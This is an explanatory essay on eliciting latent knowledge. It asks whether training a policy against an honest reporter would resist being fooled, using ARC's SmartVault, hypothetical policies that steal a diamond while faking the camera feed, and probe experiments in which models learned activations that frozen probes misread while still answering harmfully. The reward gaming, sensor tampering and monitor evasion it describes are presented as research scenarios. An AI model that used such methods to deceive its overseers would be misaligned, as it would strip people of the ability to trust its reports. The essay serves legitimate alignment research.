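# Would a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge survive being optimized against?

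## Predictors, reporters and what a worst-case solution promises

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that never appear in its ordinary outputs and that people can't check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu named the problem and gave it its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend.

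ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, getting honest answers out of a model however training shaped it. Nobody has such a method, but what it could withstand matters because its most tempting use is as an optimization target. A search or training run could reward the plans the method rates as safe and discard the rest, for any length of time. Ordinary detectors tend to fail under such optimization. There is an argument that a worst-case method would not, because the only way around it would be to change what the model knows. Whether that argument holds depends on exactly what the method guarantees and which parts of the system the optimization can change.

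### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building with sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the actuators, so they build an AI to operate them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that learns to forecast what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions. People rate predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then evaluates many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage is rated best.

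The people never have to understand the actions, which makes the design powerful but also allows it to fail. One action sequence keeps the diamond on its pedestal by dropping the robber through a trapdoor. Another puts a fake on the pedestal, or feeds the camera a picture of the diamond while somebody walks off with the real one. If the predicted footage looks equally good, the search does not favor the plan that protects the diamond.

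More cameras would help for a while, especially cameras that watch each other, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. Relying on them would be an empirical bet that extra sensors can keep up with a more capable planner, and the owners would end up buying equipment to protect the diamond from their own security system. A human guard who checks in person is also a sensor, and a capable enough SmartVault could incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report.

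But the predictor already contains the missing information. If a plan tampers with the camera and the predictor still forecasts the footage correctly, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere, because the footage no longer shows the room. The missing fact, that the diamond is gone, is also easy for anyone to understand, however strangely the diamond disappeared.

So the owners add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. They ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and discard every plan for which it answers no, without needing to learn how the theft would have worked.

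### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, with plans simple enough for people to follow every step and attempts at tampering too clumsy to miss. People label what happened and train the reporter on the labels, hoping that it will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder.

To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with a very simple internal structure, a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities that let one work out how likely some values are once others are fixed. In this scenario, people also use a Bayes net, but a different one. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net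 might have no such variable, only an enormous list of points in space and what occupies each.

One possible reporter is the direct translator. It finds the diamond in the predictor's list, checks which human category its position belongs to, and answers accordingly. It fills in the human's picture of the world with what the human *should* believe.

Another is the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from looking at them. It fills in the same picture with what the human *would* believe. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two answer like this:

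| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, simple plan | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, obvious tampering | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering no human could spot | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data, since people can't reliably label the third. The reporters give the same answers on those rows, so their training loss is identical and the data doesn't favour the honest one. Labelling errors would favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while the direct translator would be penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume error-free labels, because the problem is hard enough without errors.

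It isn't obvious which of the two reporters would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters. If the result is the human simulator, the owners still have their original problem, because the search can do well by tampering in ways that would fool a person.

### What a solution has to deliver

ARC's formal statement of the problem applies to nearly any model that gradient descent can train, not just the one in the vault example. It starts from what ARC calls the unaligned benchmark, which consists of an architecture *M*, a loss function *L*, and an optimization algorithm that picks parameters to make *L* small. The loss might measure how well the model predicts video or human labels for images, or it might stand in for reward in a system that acts in the real world and collects reward afterwards.

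A solution supplies a modified architecture, *M*⁺, and a way of training it that uses about as much computation as training *M*. *M*⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as *M*, but can also answer a question *Q* in natural language after it has produced everything else. The training may optimize everything together on a modified loss, or train *M* first and then fine-tune it to answer questions. The finished model has to meet three conditions.

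1. It runs in about the same time as the original.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss on the original task is about as low as the original's.
3. When somebody does ask, it gives an answer "which it does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer".

The third condition is the honesty test, which forbids answering that the diamond is safe when the model has worked out otherwise. If a very clever thief has fooled the predictor, it may say the diamond is safe and the solution still counts as a success. The word "unambiguously" further limits the condition to what ARC calls narrow elicitation, meaning questions that people already understand, with answers that would be clear to anyone who saw what was going on. ARC has no formal definition of "know" and relies on a list of informal signs, on the grounds that the proposals so far fail in cases where nobody would dispute that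 the model knew.

The honesty test would be close to worthless without the other two conditions. A model that has learned nothing passes it, because it has no information that one answer is worse than another. The loss condition excludes that model. The limits on running time and training computation exclude a different cheat, in which human scientists and their AI assistants study the world until they have learned as much as the model has. ARC worries that if honest systems need much more computation than dishonest ones, someone will deploy the dishonest ones.

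### Builder, breaker and the meaning of "worst case"

ARC tests ideas on paper, in a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the world and the model's internals could be, and a bad reporter that the strategy might produce in that case. The builder can object that the story is inconsistent or that the strategy would have found the good reporter. The strategy fails if the builder's objection does not hold, however unlikely the breaker's story is.

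The breaker won the first round with the human simulator. In the next, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets some training examples wrong, while the direct translator gets them right. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more patient observer who checks all hundred. This reporter fits the new data perfectly but fails later, when the SmartVault uses some fact about transistors that no human knows.

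The builder might then stop trying to fix the data and instead penalize bad reporters for their structure. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs something more like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor's net bigger. The dictionary grows with the net, with no obvious limit, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator and the penalty favours it instead.

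A cleverer penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute whether the robber takes the diamond before it can compute what the final seconds of footage look like, so an honest reporter can stop reading early, and the builder rewards stopping early. The breaker responds with a robber who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber has rigged the camera, the theft is still undecided, but the owners are already certain to believe the diamond is there. A reporter that stops reading at that point can answer "safe" based on what the owners will believe, which is the failure the builder set out to prevent.

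The entries to a public contest that ARC ran in early 2022 followed the same pattern. One prize-winning idea in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* relies on continuity. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for attempts nine and ten, while the human simulator flips from "stolen" to "safe", so perhaps training could penalize sudden flips between similar situations. But the situations have to be similar inside the predictor, and a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting one "not" barely changes the text but reverses what it says about the world. With such a predictor, the honest reporter would be the one whose answers flip suddenly, so the penalty would count against it.

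The breaker may also assume that the reporter schemes. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center warned entrants that a breaker will often pick the case where the model chooses its answers specifically to make the training loss small. A proposal must either show that training wouldn't produce such a model or work even if it does.

This game defines "worst case". Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works "no matter how SGD shapes its mind internally", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent. They want this partly because they fear that a method that works on human-level systems could break soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. The worst-case approach is also convenient, because a few people can try a dozen strategies on paper in the time it takes to test one experimentally.

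An elicitation procedure *E* takes a trained model *M* and produces a reporter, *E*(*M*). The worst-case guarantee is that for every *M* in some stated class, *E*(*M*) never gives an answer that *M* unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The guarantee is a property of the procedure, and it covers each reporter only when used with the model it was produced from. If *N* is another model in the class with different internals, the guarantee covers *E*(*N*) but not *E*(*M*) connected to *N*.

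"Worst case" here ranges over models rather than over every input that one model might meet. ARC's test cases do include inputs on which no person could spot the tampering, and the whole purpose is to get honest answers on those. But the game mostly ignores isolated glitches. Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside reporters like one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary pressure towards simpler solutions to remove such oddities in training. That seems a fair way to keep the research moving, but the honesty condition, read literally, has no exceptions for rare inputs. A proposal could therefore survive every round of the game and still leave a reporter with a few freak errors, which a search through billions of plans is well suited to finding.

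### Where the knowledge sits

In the SmartVault, the predictor forecasts what a plan would do, and a separate search chooses the plan. Training adjusts the predictor only to make its forecasts more accurate, so a favorable report on a plan has no effect on the predictor's parameters. The search can look for plans about which the reporter is wrong, but it can't remove the predictor's knowledge of what a plan would do.

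Real systems would be more complicated. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search, but they note that a more interesting system might learn a policy (here, a network that proposes actions) or a value function that estimates how promising a position is. These learned models may have latent knowledge of their own, in which case the ELK problem arises for each of them too. The predictor may also need retraining on increasingly sophisticated plans, since it can't forecast the results of plans unlike any it has seen. The chooser would then influence the predictor through the data it generates, although the reward would still never be used to update the predictor's parameters.

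Some current proposals rely on a separation of this kind. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that must state its reasoning about hidden variables explicitly in natural language. Training feeds these statements back into the predictor, so they have to improve its accuracy, and penalizes plausible rationales that don't fit the probabilities the predictor assigns elsewhere. The paper claims only that this "partially mitigates" the ELK problem. The method covers knowledge that the model can put into words, while the hard cases in ARC's game mostly involve knowledge that may be hard to verbalize.

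The other arrangement, called model-free reinforcement learning, has no separate predictor. A single network takes in observations and puts out actions, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Developers train many of today's language-model agents in broadly this way. The parameters that choose the network's actions also store whatever it has learned about cameras and diamonds, and the reporter gets its answers from that same network. Every update that makes the network better at earning reward can therefore also change its knowledge or how it stores that knowledge.

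Christiano and colleagues say that their problem statement carries over "almost verbatim" to agents of this sort, and it does, because it requires only a model, a loss and some knowledge that helps to lower the loss. But in the single network, the process optimizing for a favourable answer from the reporter can also directly change what the reporter reads, whereas a search over a separate predictor cannot. An argument that the reporter is safe from pressure in the vault therefore needs at least one extra step before it applies to the agent.

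### The state of the problem in 2026

Christiano and colleagues did not find a worst-case solution in their 2021 report, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one is possible. The 2022 contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it didn't produce one either. An entry could win without being a worst-case solution, as long as it survived the known counterexamples and forced ARC to think of a new counterexample.

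That is still how things stand. In the clearest recent result, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based on feedback about an agent's behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The question remains open despite the title, because the theorem as stated doesn't cover strategies that also examine a model's internals. ARC had told contest entrants in 2022 that better data alone would probably not be enough and that a solution would have to "open up the black box".

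ARC has moved to more basic work. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, sketched its next idea after the contest, which was to understand why a model normally does well and then flag the cases where it does well for some other reason, such as a tampered camera. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, Michael Winer, speaking for himself, writes that nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now works on predicting how a network will behave by analysing its workings instead of sampling its outputs. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

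## Why a worst-case reporter should not be fooled, step by step

Christiano and colleagues hoped to combine an elicitation procedure that works in the worst case, if one were found, with other techniques to construct reward signals "that we would be happy for AIs to actually maximize". According to a footnote, developers could use the reward directly in model-free reinforcement learning or search a predictor's forecasts for plans that earn it. Either way, the reporter's answers would become part of the optimization target rather than only informing a person's decision.

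### The reward ARC hoped to build

ARC illustrates the plan with a deliberately silly AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is intelligent enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everybody to rate its cakes 10.

ARC would like to have the knowledge Cakey gains in training without training Cakey. So people first search for instructions that would let them bake equally good cakes with AI help. The best instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation". People then need ELK to translate what the simulation represents into things they care about, such as whether anyone is still alive. They use those answers to score predicted futures. They then train a reward model, a network that reproduces their scores, and use it to train a second Cakey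 that ought to be safe. Christiano and colleagues think ELK contains much of the plan's difficulty.

Judging whether a future is good would go far beyond narrow elicitation, so a person asks the reporter only about the next 24 hours, for instance whether they would get fed. From all the futures the AI is considering, they pick the person they would most trust to make the next choice, who may be a future self or someone else. That person picks someone further in the future, and the chain continues for a long time. The AI predicts the choices of these future people, who exist only in its forecasts. It then takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

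Each choice in the chain depends only on ordinary facts, but one wrong answer affects every later choice. If a plan could replace the trusted person with a lookalike and still get the answer "yes, that's her", the lookalike would choose who came next. Optimizing for this reward would favour such a plan if one existed and the lookalike were easier to please than she was.

The same report lists "thinking about Goodharting" among the things ARC isn't doing. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people wanted from it once they optimize for the measure. It seems odd to set this aside when the plan is to maximize a reward. Christiano and colleagues expect some of the neglected problems to come up again, and would rather deal with them in a concrete situation than in the abstract.

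But there is also reason to hope that Goodhart's law would do little damage here. The law applies when the measure and the target differ, which in the SmartVault means that some plans score well even though the diamond is gone. If the reporter is honest about every plan that loses the diamond, optimization can't find a plan like that.

The last step of the Cakey plan may reopen the gap, because a reward model that copies people's scores can make its own errors even if every answer behind those scores was honest. ARC calls its ideas rough and acknowledges many potential problems at each step, so this problem doesn't refute them. But the case for optimism applies to a reporter that contributes directly to the reward, and developers who replace it with a learned copy would need a separate argument for the copy.

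Developers may also have more modest reasons to train against a reporter. *Adversarial training against goal misgeneralization is ELK* considers a model that may have learned a wrong goal that matched the right one throughout training. Developers would like to search for situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour and train the bad behaviour away. But putting the model in those situations may be dangerous, so they need another way to find out what it would do. If they can't trust that method, they end up training against apparent failures, which can disappear without the model becoming any safer.

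### Earlier versions of the argument

The basic idea, which is older than ELK, is that an agent should have trouble exploiting an overseer that knows everything the agent knows. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, describes a strong agent overseeing a weaker one. The weaker agent produces an action *y* and receives a reward *B*(*y*). The overseer wants actions with high *U*(*y*), its own utility. If *B*(*y*) is an efficient estimate of *U*(*y*) relative to the weaker agent, then from that agent's point of view, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing *U*. "Efficient" here means roughly that the weaker agent can't predict which way the estimate is wrong.

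If the weaker agent knew of an action that the overseer overrates, it could predict the direction of the overseer's error, and the overseer's estimate wouldn't be efficient. So under an efficient overseer, the agent knows of no overrated action to choose.

Arbital adds that the overseer can fail to be efficient even when it is smarter than the agent. The standard example is plagiarism. An agent that copies a passage from an obscure book knows where the passage came from, while a much cleverer reader who has never seen the book may not. A solution to ELK would supply the missing fact, because the overseer could ask the agent whether it copied the passage.

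Christiano tried to state the required relationship more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*, written before the ELK report. The post asks what it would take for an overseer to be better informed than the particular computation it is watching. Write *P* for the expectations of a person comparing the two, *O* for the overseer's expectations, and *Q* for any expectations that one could reasonably ascribe to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if

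*P*[*X* | Φ(*O*, *Q*)] = *P*[*O*[*X*] | Φ(*O*, *Q*)]

for every bounded quantity *X* and every sufficiently simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. In words, the person may learn anything they like about what the overseer and the computation believe, and their best guess about *X* will still be the overseer's. If the overseer puts the chance of a theft at 90% and the computation puts it at 5%, the person goes with 90%.

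If the computation forms a plan to trick its overseer, and the overseer dominates it in this sense, the person doesn't expect the plan to succeed. Christiano notes that someone who selects from many computations may still find one that does trick its overseer. He answers this objection by applying the condition to the entire process, including the selection.

The objection matters for training because gradient descent is a selection process. A policy can exploit the reporter without modeling it. The policy might have acquired, for unrelated reasons, a behavior that happens to make the reporter answer wrongly, and training would strengthen that behavior because it increases reward. An overseer that checks only for deliberate attempts to deceive it would miss this.

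The worst-case guarantee for ELK handles selection more directly because it covers every model in the stated class. Selecting from that class therefore can't turn up a model that fools the reporter, whether on purpose or by chance. The guarantee is also about what the reporter will do, whereas Christiano's condition is about what somebody expects, and he accepts that bad things could still happen when it holds.

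The remaining part of the argument concerns what the AI doesn't know, and a comment on *Is ELK enough?* states it most clearly. The post argues that even a full solution to ELK could leave people misinformed about the diamond. The commenter replied that an AI with such a solution can give false answers about things it doesn't know, but it can't use those things against people, because it doesn't know them.

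The author replied that the standard ELK design separates the predictor from the planner. The planner could prepare a betrayal that the predictor hasn't worked out, and the reporter reads only the predictor. The commenter had in mind a different design, with most of the computation in shared layers and three small heads on top for predicting, acting and reporting. If nearly all the relevant knowledge is in the shared layers, the reporter can access it. To be surer, developers could also feed the planner's activations to the reporter.

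Neither Arbital nor Christiano combines these pieces into a single argument about training a policy against an ELK reporter. The five-premise version is a reconstruction.

### The argument and its five premises

Let *E* be the elicitation procedure and *K* the class of models for which it comes with a guarantee. For every model *M* in *K* and every situation *s*:

> If *M* knows in *s* that the outcome is unsafe, then *E*(*M*) does not answer "safe" in *s*.

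Developers now train *M* against the reporter. They give the policy its usual reward when the reporter answers "safe" and no reward when it answers "unsafe". After many updates they have a different model, *M*′.

Suppose *M*′ has learned to fool the reporter. Then in some situation, *M*′ knows the outcome is unsafe and the reporter answers "safe". But if *M*′ belongs to *K* and the answer came from *E*(*M*′), the guarantee rules this out. So *M*′ can't have learned to fool the reporter, and if it does harm and still gets its reward, it must not know about the harm.

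The argument is short because the guarantee does nearly all the work. It still needs five premises to get from there to a safe diamond:

1. **The reporter is rebuilt.** The answers that determine the reward of *M*′ come from *E*(*M*′), rather than from the reporter that developers originally made for *M*.
2. ***M*′ lies in *K*.** Training against the reporter hasn't produced a kind of model that the guarantee doesn't cover.
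3. **Harm implies knowledge.** If a plan by *M*′ would do serious harm, *M*′ knows that it would.
4. **The questions cover the harm.** People ask at least one question whose honest answer would reveal it.
5. **The guarantee has no exceptions.** It holds in every situation, including very rare ones.

If developers rebuild the reporter, the new model stays in the class and the guarantee has no exceptions, then the reporter won't be fooled. But even a perfectly honest reporter won't help the diamond's owners if the policy doesn't know that it is giving the diamond away, or if they never ask a question that would reveal this. Concluding that a harmful plan earns nothing therefore requires two more premises: that the policy knows about any harm its plan would cause, and that the questions cover that harm. Any of the five premises could fail while the others hold, so each has to be tested in turn.

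Rebuilding the reporter and keeping the model in the class matter only when optimization changes the model, as it does in a single network trained by reward. The SmartVault's search doesn't change the predictor, so *M*′ is the same as *M* until someone retrains the predictor.

If the vault uses a learned planner instead of a brute-force search, though, *M* has to include the planner so that the reporter can access the planner's latent knowledge.

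### Why a thief would usually know

The assumption that harm implies knowledge is more plausible for the harm ELK is mainly about, which looks fine on camera, than for harm in general, since people often do harm without knowing it.

Christiano and colleagues list some ways a camera could show happy, healthy people when something has gone badly wrong: the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the people on screen may be automata or actors. They note that each of these could end up looking like almost anything. It looks normal only because somebody put in extra work to make it look that way. Whatever does that work usually has to keep track of both what is really happening and what the camera should show.

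ARC's informal signs of knowledge fit such a case well. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation gives the model its low loss. A policy that switches the camera to old footage just as a robber's hand reaches the glass must have something inside it that tracks the hand. If an engineer scrambled that part, the switch would come at the wrong moment and the policy would lose reward.

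Another sign is that the model's output does much better in the actual world than it would if the false answer were true. Showing old footage helps if the diamond has been stolen, because it hides the theft. If the diamond were safe on its pedestal, the live picture would have done just as well.

The argument is appealing mainly because the information that would reveal the theft is also the information the policy needs to carry it out. A policy that gets rid of this information should therefore become worse at stealing. It might become only slightly worse, though, because a crude routine that needs very little information might be enough.

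ARC's signs don't settle every case. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that permanently feeds the sensors fake data. A predictor that accounts for this no longer needs to track the physical diamond, because nothing that happens to it will affect the footage. It can save computation by using its one diamond variable to track the fake diamond. An honest translation of that variable would then be "yes, the diamond is in the vault", even if someone had taken the real one.

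The predictor would still know that the sensors were compromised, so asking about the sensors would reveal the problem, but only if the owners thought to ask. Even with a simple fact about a diamond, the predictor may know the answer to one question but not to another.

### What an ordinary detector lacks

Developers can build an ordinary detector by collecting examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, training a classifier to tell them apart, and testing it on examples they held back. Even if it scores very well, the score applies only to models and situations like the ones in the sample, and the detector probably makes some mistakes even there.

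Those mistakes do not depend on what the policy knows, so the detector can misread a policy that understands it has stolen the diamond. If developers then reward policies for passing the detector, training selects for policies that it misreads. The detector's accuracy before training started is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the policies that training finds.

This is a familiar weakness. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs chosen to make a system fail. Even AlphaZero, which plays board games far better than any human, turned out to be highly vulnerable, though many people had expected the problem to go away as systems improved. FAR.AI concludes that worst-case performance may continue to lag behind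 average performance, and that many alignment proposals would fail as a result.

If the reporter is just another network that did well on a test, the FAR.AI argument applies to it in full, even if it is called a solution to ELK. A worst-case guarantee would have to come from something other than a high test score. None of this shows that a worst-case reporter is impossible.

Training can get a policy past an ordinary detector by changing something the detector responds to, without removing any of the policy's knowledge or skill. If the reporter's worst-case guarantee is real and the other premises hold, the policy can get past it only if it no longer knows about the theft.

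### Four policies for the SmartVault

A small example with made-up numbers shows the difference this makes. The owners give a reward of 1 for each night the camera shows the diamond in place all night, and training can produce any of four policies.

Policy A really guards the diamond. Robbers get through on one night in five, in plain view of the camera, so A averages 0.8.

Policy B knowingly takes the diamond out of the vault itself and fakes the feed. Robbers then have nothing to steal and can't spoil the picture, so B averages 1.0.

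Policy C does the same as B and knows the same things, but its internal representation of the theft is different.

Policy D also removes the diamond and fakes the feed, but without knowing it, because nothing in D represents what happens to the diamond. D runs a fixed routine that training reinforced because it earned reward. The routine works less well than a deliberate theft, so D's average reward is 1.0 − *c*, where *c* is the amount lost.

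The owners then add a check. If it reports a theft, the reward for that night is 0. The average rewards come out like this:

| Policy | No check | Ordinary detector that misreads C | Worst-case reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: guards the diamond | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B: steals knowingly | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: steals knowingly, different representation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D: steals without knowing | 1.0 − *c* | 1.0 − *c* | 1.0 − *c* |

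The example assumes that training finds the policy with the highest reward. Real reinforcement learning often doesn't, and might never come across C or D. That could protect the owners in practice, but they can't count on it in a worst-case argument.

Without a check, B and C score highest and the owners lose the diamond. With the ordinary detector, C still earns 1.0, so training selects C. The detector does catch B, so it may look successful to anyone who tests it on policies like B. But the diamond is still stolen, and the owners now also have a false assurance that it is safe.

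The worst-case reporter gives both B and C a reward of 0. The guarantee holds however C represents the theft, because it covers every model in the class and the owners have rebuilt the reporter for C. If they had used the reporter they built for B on C, they would have no guarantee, and C might well get a reward of 1.0 again.

The check doesn't penalize A. On nights when the diamond stays put, A knows the diamond is there, and the full guarantee forbids any answer that the model knows is worse than another. The guarantee therefore rules out false alarms about A as well as false reassurance about B.

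D is a harder case because it doesn't know about the theft. The guarantee therefore allows the reporter to answer "safe", and in the worst case it always does. A then scores 0.8 and D scores 1.0 − *c*, so training selects A only if *c* is greater than 0.2. If *c* is 0.3, D averages 0.7 and the diamond stays in the vault. If *c* is 0.1, D averages 0.9, and training selects a policy that loses the diamond even though the reporter never gave an answer the policy knew to be false.

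The 0.2 is the difference between what a perfect fake earns and what honest guarding earns. If better robbers cut A's average to 0.5, ignorance would have to lower a policy's score by more than 0.5 for A to win. So the harder the job is to do honestly, the more the owners depend on ignorance lowering the score. They can't make up for this with a harsher penalty for the thefts the reporter finds. Even a penalty of a thousand points per theft would make no difference to D, because the reporter doesn't find any.

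## A fixed reporter and one rebuilt as the model changes

In the four-policy example, policy C stole the diamond with the same knowledge as B but represented the theft differently. The worst-case reporter caught C only because the owners had rebuilt it for C. The argument fails without that rebuilding, which could take a lot of resources.

### One reporter per model, or one for all of them

"An honest reporter for any predictor" can mean two things:

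- For every model, there is a reporter that is honest about that model.
- There is one reporter that is honest about every model.

If *H*(*R*, *M*) means "*R* is honest about *M*", the first is ∀*M* ∃*R* *H*(*R*, *M*) and the second is ∃*R* ∀*M* *H*(*R*, *M*). The second implies the first, but the converse fails because the honest reporter may differ from model to model.

A solution to ELK guarantees an honest reporter only for a given predictor, and Christiano and colleagues don't expect that reporter to transfer to another model. The direct translator interprets the internal states of one particular predictor. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net are equal. That works only while those two nodes keep their meaning, and many changes to the net would turn the answers into gibberish. The human simulator reads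 only the nodes that represent the video, so it keeps giving plausible answers however the other nodes change.

ARC tried to exploit this difference by penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker countered with a bad reporter that memorizes its own predictor and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. If the predictor is simple to describe, memorizing it adds little complexity to the reporter. So a reporter that stops working when the model changes isn't necessarily honest. But one that keeps giving sensible-looking answers while training reshapes the model should worry its owners, because a human simulator would do the same.

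A single program could technically get around the order of the quantifiers by taking the whole model as input, running the elicitation procedure on it, and using the resulting reporter to answer. That program would be honest about every model the guarantee covers, but only because it rebuilds the reporter for every question. It would also break ARC's limit on running time. Here, a fixed reporter means one that has fixed parameters and reads only the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output.

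### Turning the axis

Suppose the policy's whole internal state is a pair of numbers. At first the state is (1, 0) when the policy knows that somebody has tampered with the camera, and (0, 0) when it knows that nobody has. The reporter reads the first number and answers "tampering" if it is at least 0.6.

Further training turns the tampering direction by an angle θ, so the state for tampering becomes (cos θ, sin θ). The fixed reporter still reads the first number, which is now cos θ. A rebuilt reporter reads along the new direction and gets cos² θ + sin² θ, which is always 1.

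| Turn | State when the policy knows of tampering | Fixed reporter reads | Fixed reporter answers | Rebuilt reporter reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | Tampering | 1 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | Tampering | 1 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | Safe | 1 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 | Safe | 1 |

The policy has lost no information in any row. The state for tampering is as far from (0, 0) as it ever was.

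The policy's behaviour needn't change either. Say the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*. If training replaces *h* with *Qh*, where *Q* is a rotation, and replaces *W* with *WQ*ᵀ, the result is *WQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Wh*, as before. The policy takes the same actions in every situation, and only the fixed reporter's reading changes.

Nonlinear steps in real networks prevent most rotations from preserving the output exactly, but swapping two units along with all their connections leaves an ordinary network's output unchanged. This rules out a single reporter that works for every model. If the second number records whether the air conditioning is on, then (1, 0) in the original model means that somebody has tampered with the camera and the air conditioning is off, but in the swapped model it means that the camera is fine and the air conditioning is on. A reporter that sees only the pair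 has to give the same answer both times, so it is wrong about one of the models, even though each model has an accurate reporter of its own.

If the policy gets more reward when the reading is low, training favors turning the axis. Developers who watched the average reading would see almost no change at first, because going from 0 to 10 degrees lowers the reading by only 0.015, while going from 50 to 60 lowers it by 0.14.

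### What happens to real probes

Researchers have run a version of this comparison with probes, small classifiers that read a network's activations. A probe is a reporter that needs little compute and answers a single question, with no guarantee that its answer is correct. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores as the only signal for making language models safer. One experiment starts from a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that has been modified to comply with harmful requests. The probes learn to separate harmful from benign answers using 750 examples of each. Training then pushes the model's activations towards what the probes classify as benign, while a second loss term keeps its outputs on ordinary requests close to the original's.

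When the experimenters froze the probes, the model learned to produce activations that the probes classified as benign, but it went on giving harmful answers. When they updated the probes after every change to the model, its answers became much less harmful, with little loss of general ability. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, one retrained model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Newly fitted probes could still separate harmful from benign about as well as probes fitted to the original model. The frozen probes therefore failed much as the toy reporter does, with the information still present and readable by a simple classifier.

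Refitting doesn't always recover everything, though. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) measured how well probes detect toxic text in a small model, Gemma-3-1B, before and after training. They used AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. When they penalized the model directly through frozen probes, new probes fitted afterwards scored between 0.957 and 0.973, about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

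Wehner and Fritz found an exception when they trained the model to prefer answers that a separate text classifier rated as less toxic. Probes fitted before that training fell to 0.866, and new probes scored only 0.770. The training didn't use any probes, so the model can't have been evading one. They warn that their results are noisy and come from a single run, so part of the gap may be luck. Still, the rebuilt reporter in the toy example reads 1 only because the example assumes that rebuilding finds the new axis. Rebuilding an ordinary probe might not find it, and a worst-case elicitation procedure would have to guarantee that it does.

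### The training loop

Write *M*ₜ for the policy after *t* updates, and *R*ₜ for the reporter that the elicitation procedure *E* produces from it. Training with a rebuilt reporter then goes like this:

1. *M*ₜ runs the vault for a batch of nights.
2. *R*ₜ reads the internal state of *M*ₜ each night and answers whether the diamond is safe.
3. A night earns its reward if the footage looks good and *R*ₜ answers "safe". Otherwise it earns nothing.
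4. The training algorithm uses these rewards to change *M*ₜ into *M*ₜ₊₁.
5. The developers discard *R*ₜ, run *E* on *M*ₜ₊₁ to get *R*ₜ₊₁, and go back to the first step.

Every reward depends on a reporter built for the policy that earned it, so the guarantee covers every answer. *R*ₜ may well give wrong answers about *M*ₜ₊₁, but it never scores *M*ₜ₊₁. If an update happens to turn the axis, the policy gains nothing, because the next reporter uses the new direction.

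This assumes that the training algorithm treats the reporter's answer as a bare score. It could instead work out how each activation would have to change to make the answer more favourable, and adjust the parameters accordingly, as the 2026 probe experiments do. Such an update can push the model directly toward activations that would fool *R*ₜ, even if *R*ₜ is perfectly honest about *M*ₜ. In the toy example, each update might turn the axis by 5 degrees, and each rebuilt reporter might correct for the turn. After 18 updates the axis has turned by 90 degrees and the policy still steals, even though every new reporter has detected the tampering. The updated probes did change the models' behaviour, so real training needn't get stuck like this, but the ELK guarantee doesn't prevent it.

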